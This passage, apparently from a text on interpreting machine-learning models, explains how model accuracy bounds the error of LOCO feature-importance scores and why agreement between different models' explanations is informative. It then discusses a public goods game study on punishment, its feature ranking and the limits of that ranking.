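Very accurate models are an exception. The bike-rental forest's squared error is about 10% of the variance in rentals, so its mean squared distance from the oracle is no more than that. By Zhao and Williamson's identity, a LOCO score can then understate a feature's population importance by at most 10% of the variance. If the score is close to zero, the data scientist can conclude that the feature explains at most about 10% of the variance beyond what the other features explain. A high score may overstate the feature's importance by more than that, because the model refitted without the feature may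 be poor.

Another check is to compare explanations from different models. Wang and colleagues found that when the explanations of equally accurate models agreed, they were more likely to match the true function, especially in how they ranked the features. Agreement on predictions was a less informative sign of a match. Explanations can also agree because all the models miss the same pattern, so the check works best with models of different types.

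In *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025) compared five models before drawing conclusions about which features matter. In a public goods game, players choose how much to pay into a common fund, which the experimenter multiplies and shares out equally. The researchers studied when a group gains from letting its members pay to punish each other. They varied 14 settings of the game across 360 conditions, with 7,100 participants. They used 320 conditions to build their models and tested them on the other 40, which they ran 8 to 12 times each.

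The models predicted the effects of punishment in the new experiments better than laypeople and experts did. The most predictive feature was whether players could communicate, followed by whether contributing was the default. Depending on the setting, punishment raised a group's earnings by up to 43% or lowered them by up to 44%.

The design of the experiments makes this ranking far more credible than one from a typical data set of customers or patients. The researchers chose the settings and spread them evenly over the possible combinations, so the features were close to independent. This removes the main source of error in Wang and colleagues' simulations. It also means shuffling a feature mostly produces games the researchers could have run.

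The ranking still depends on the range of games, in which groups had 2 to 20 members and played 1 to 30 rounds. A wider or narrower range could change how much each setting matters. A high rank also does not give a simple rule for using punishment, because many of the settings interact. For example, how much the effect of punishment improves with longer games depends on whether the players can talk to each other.
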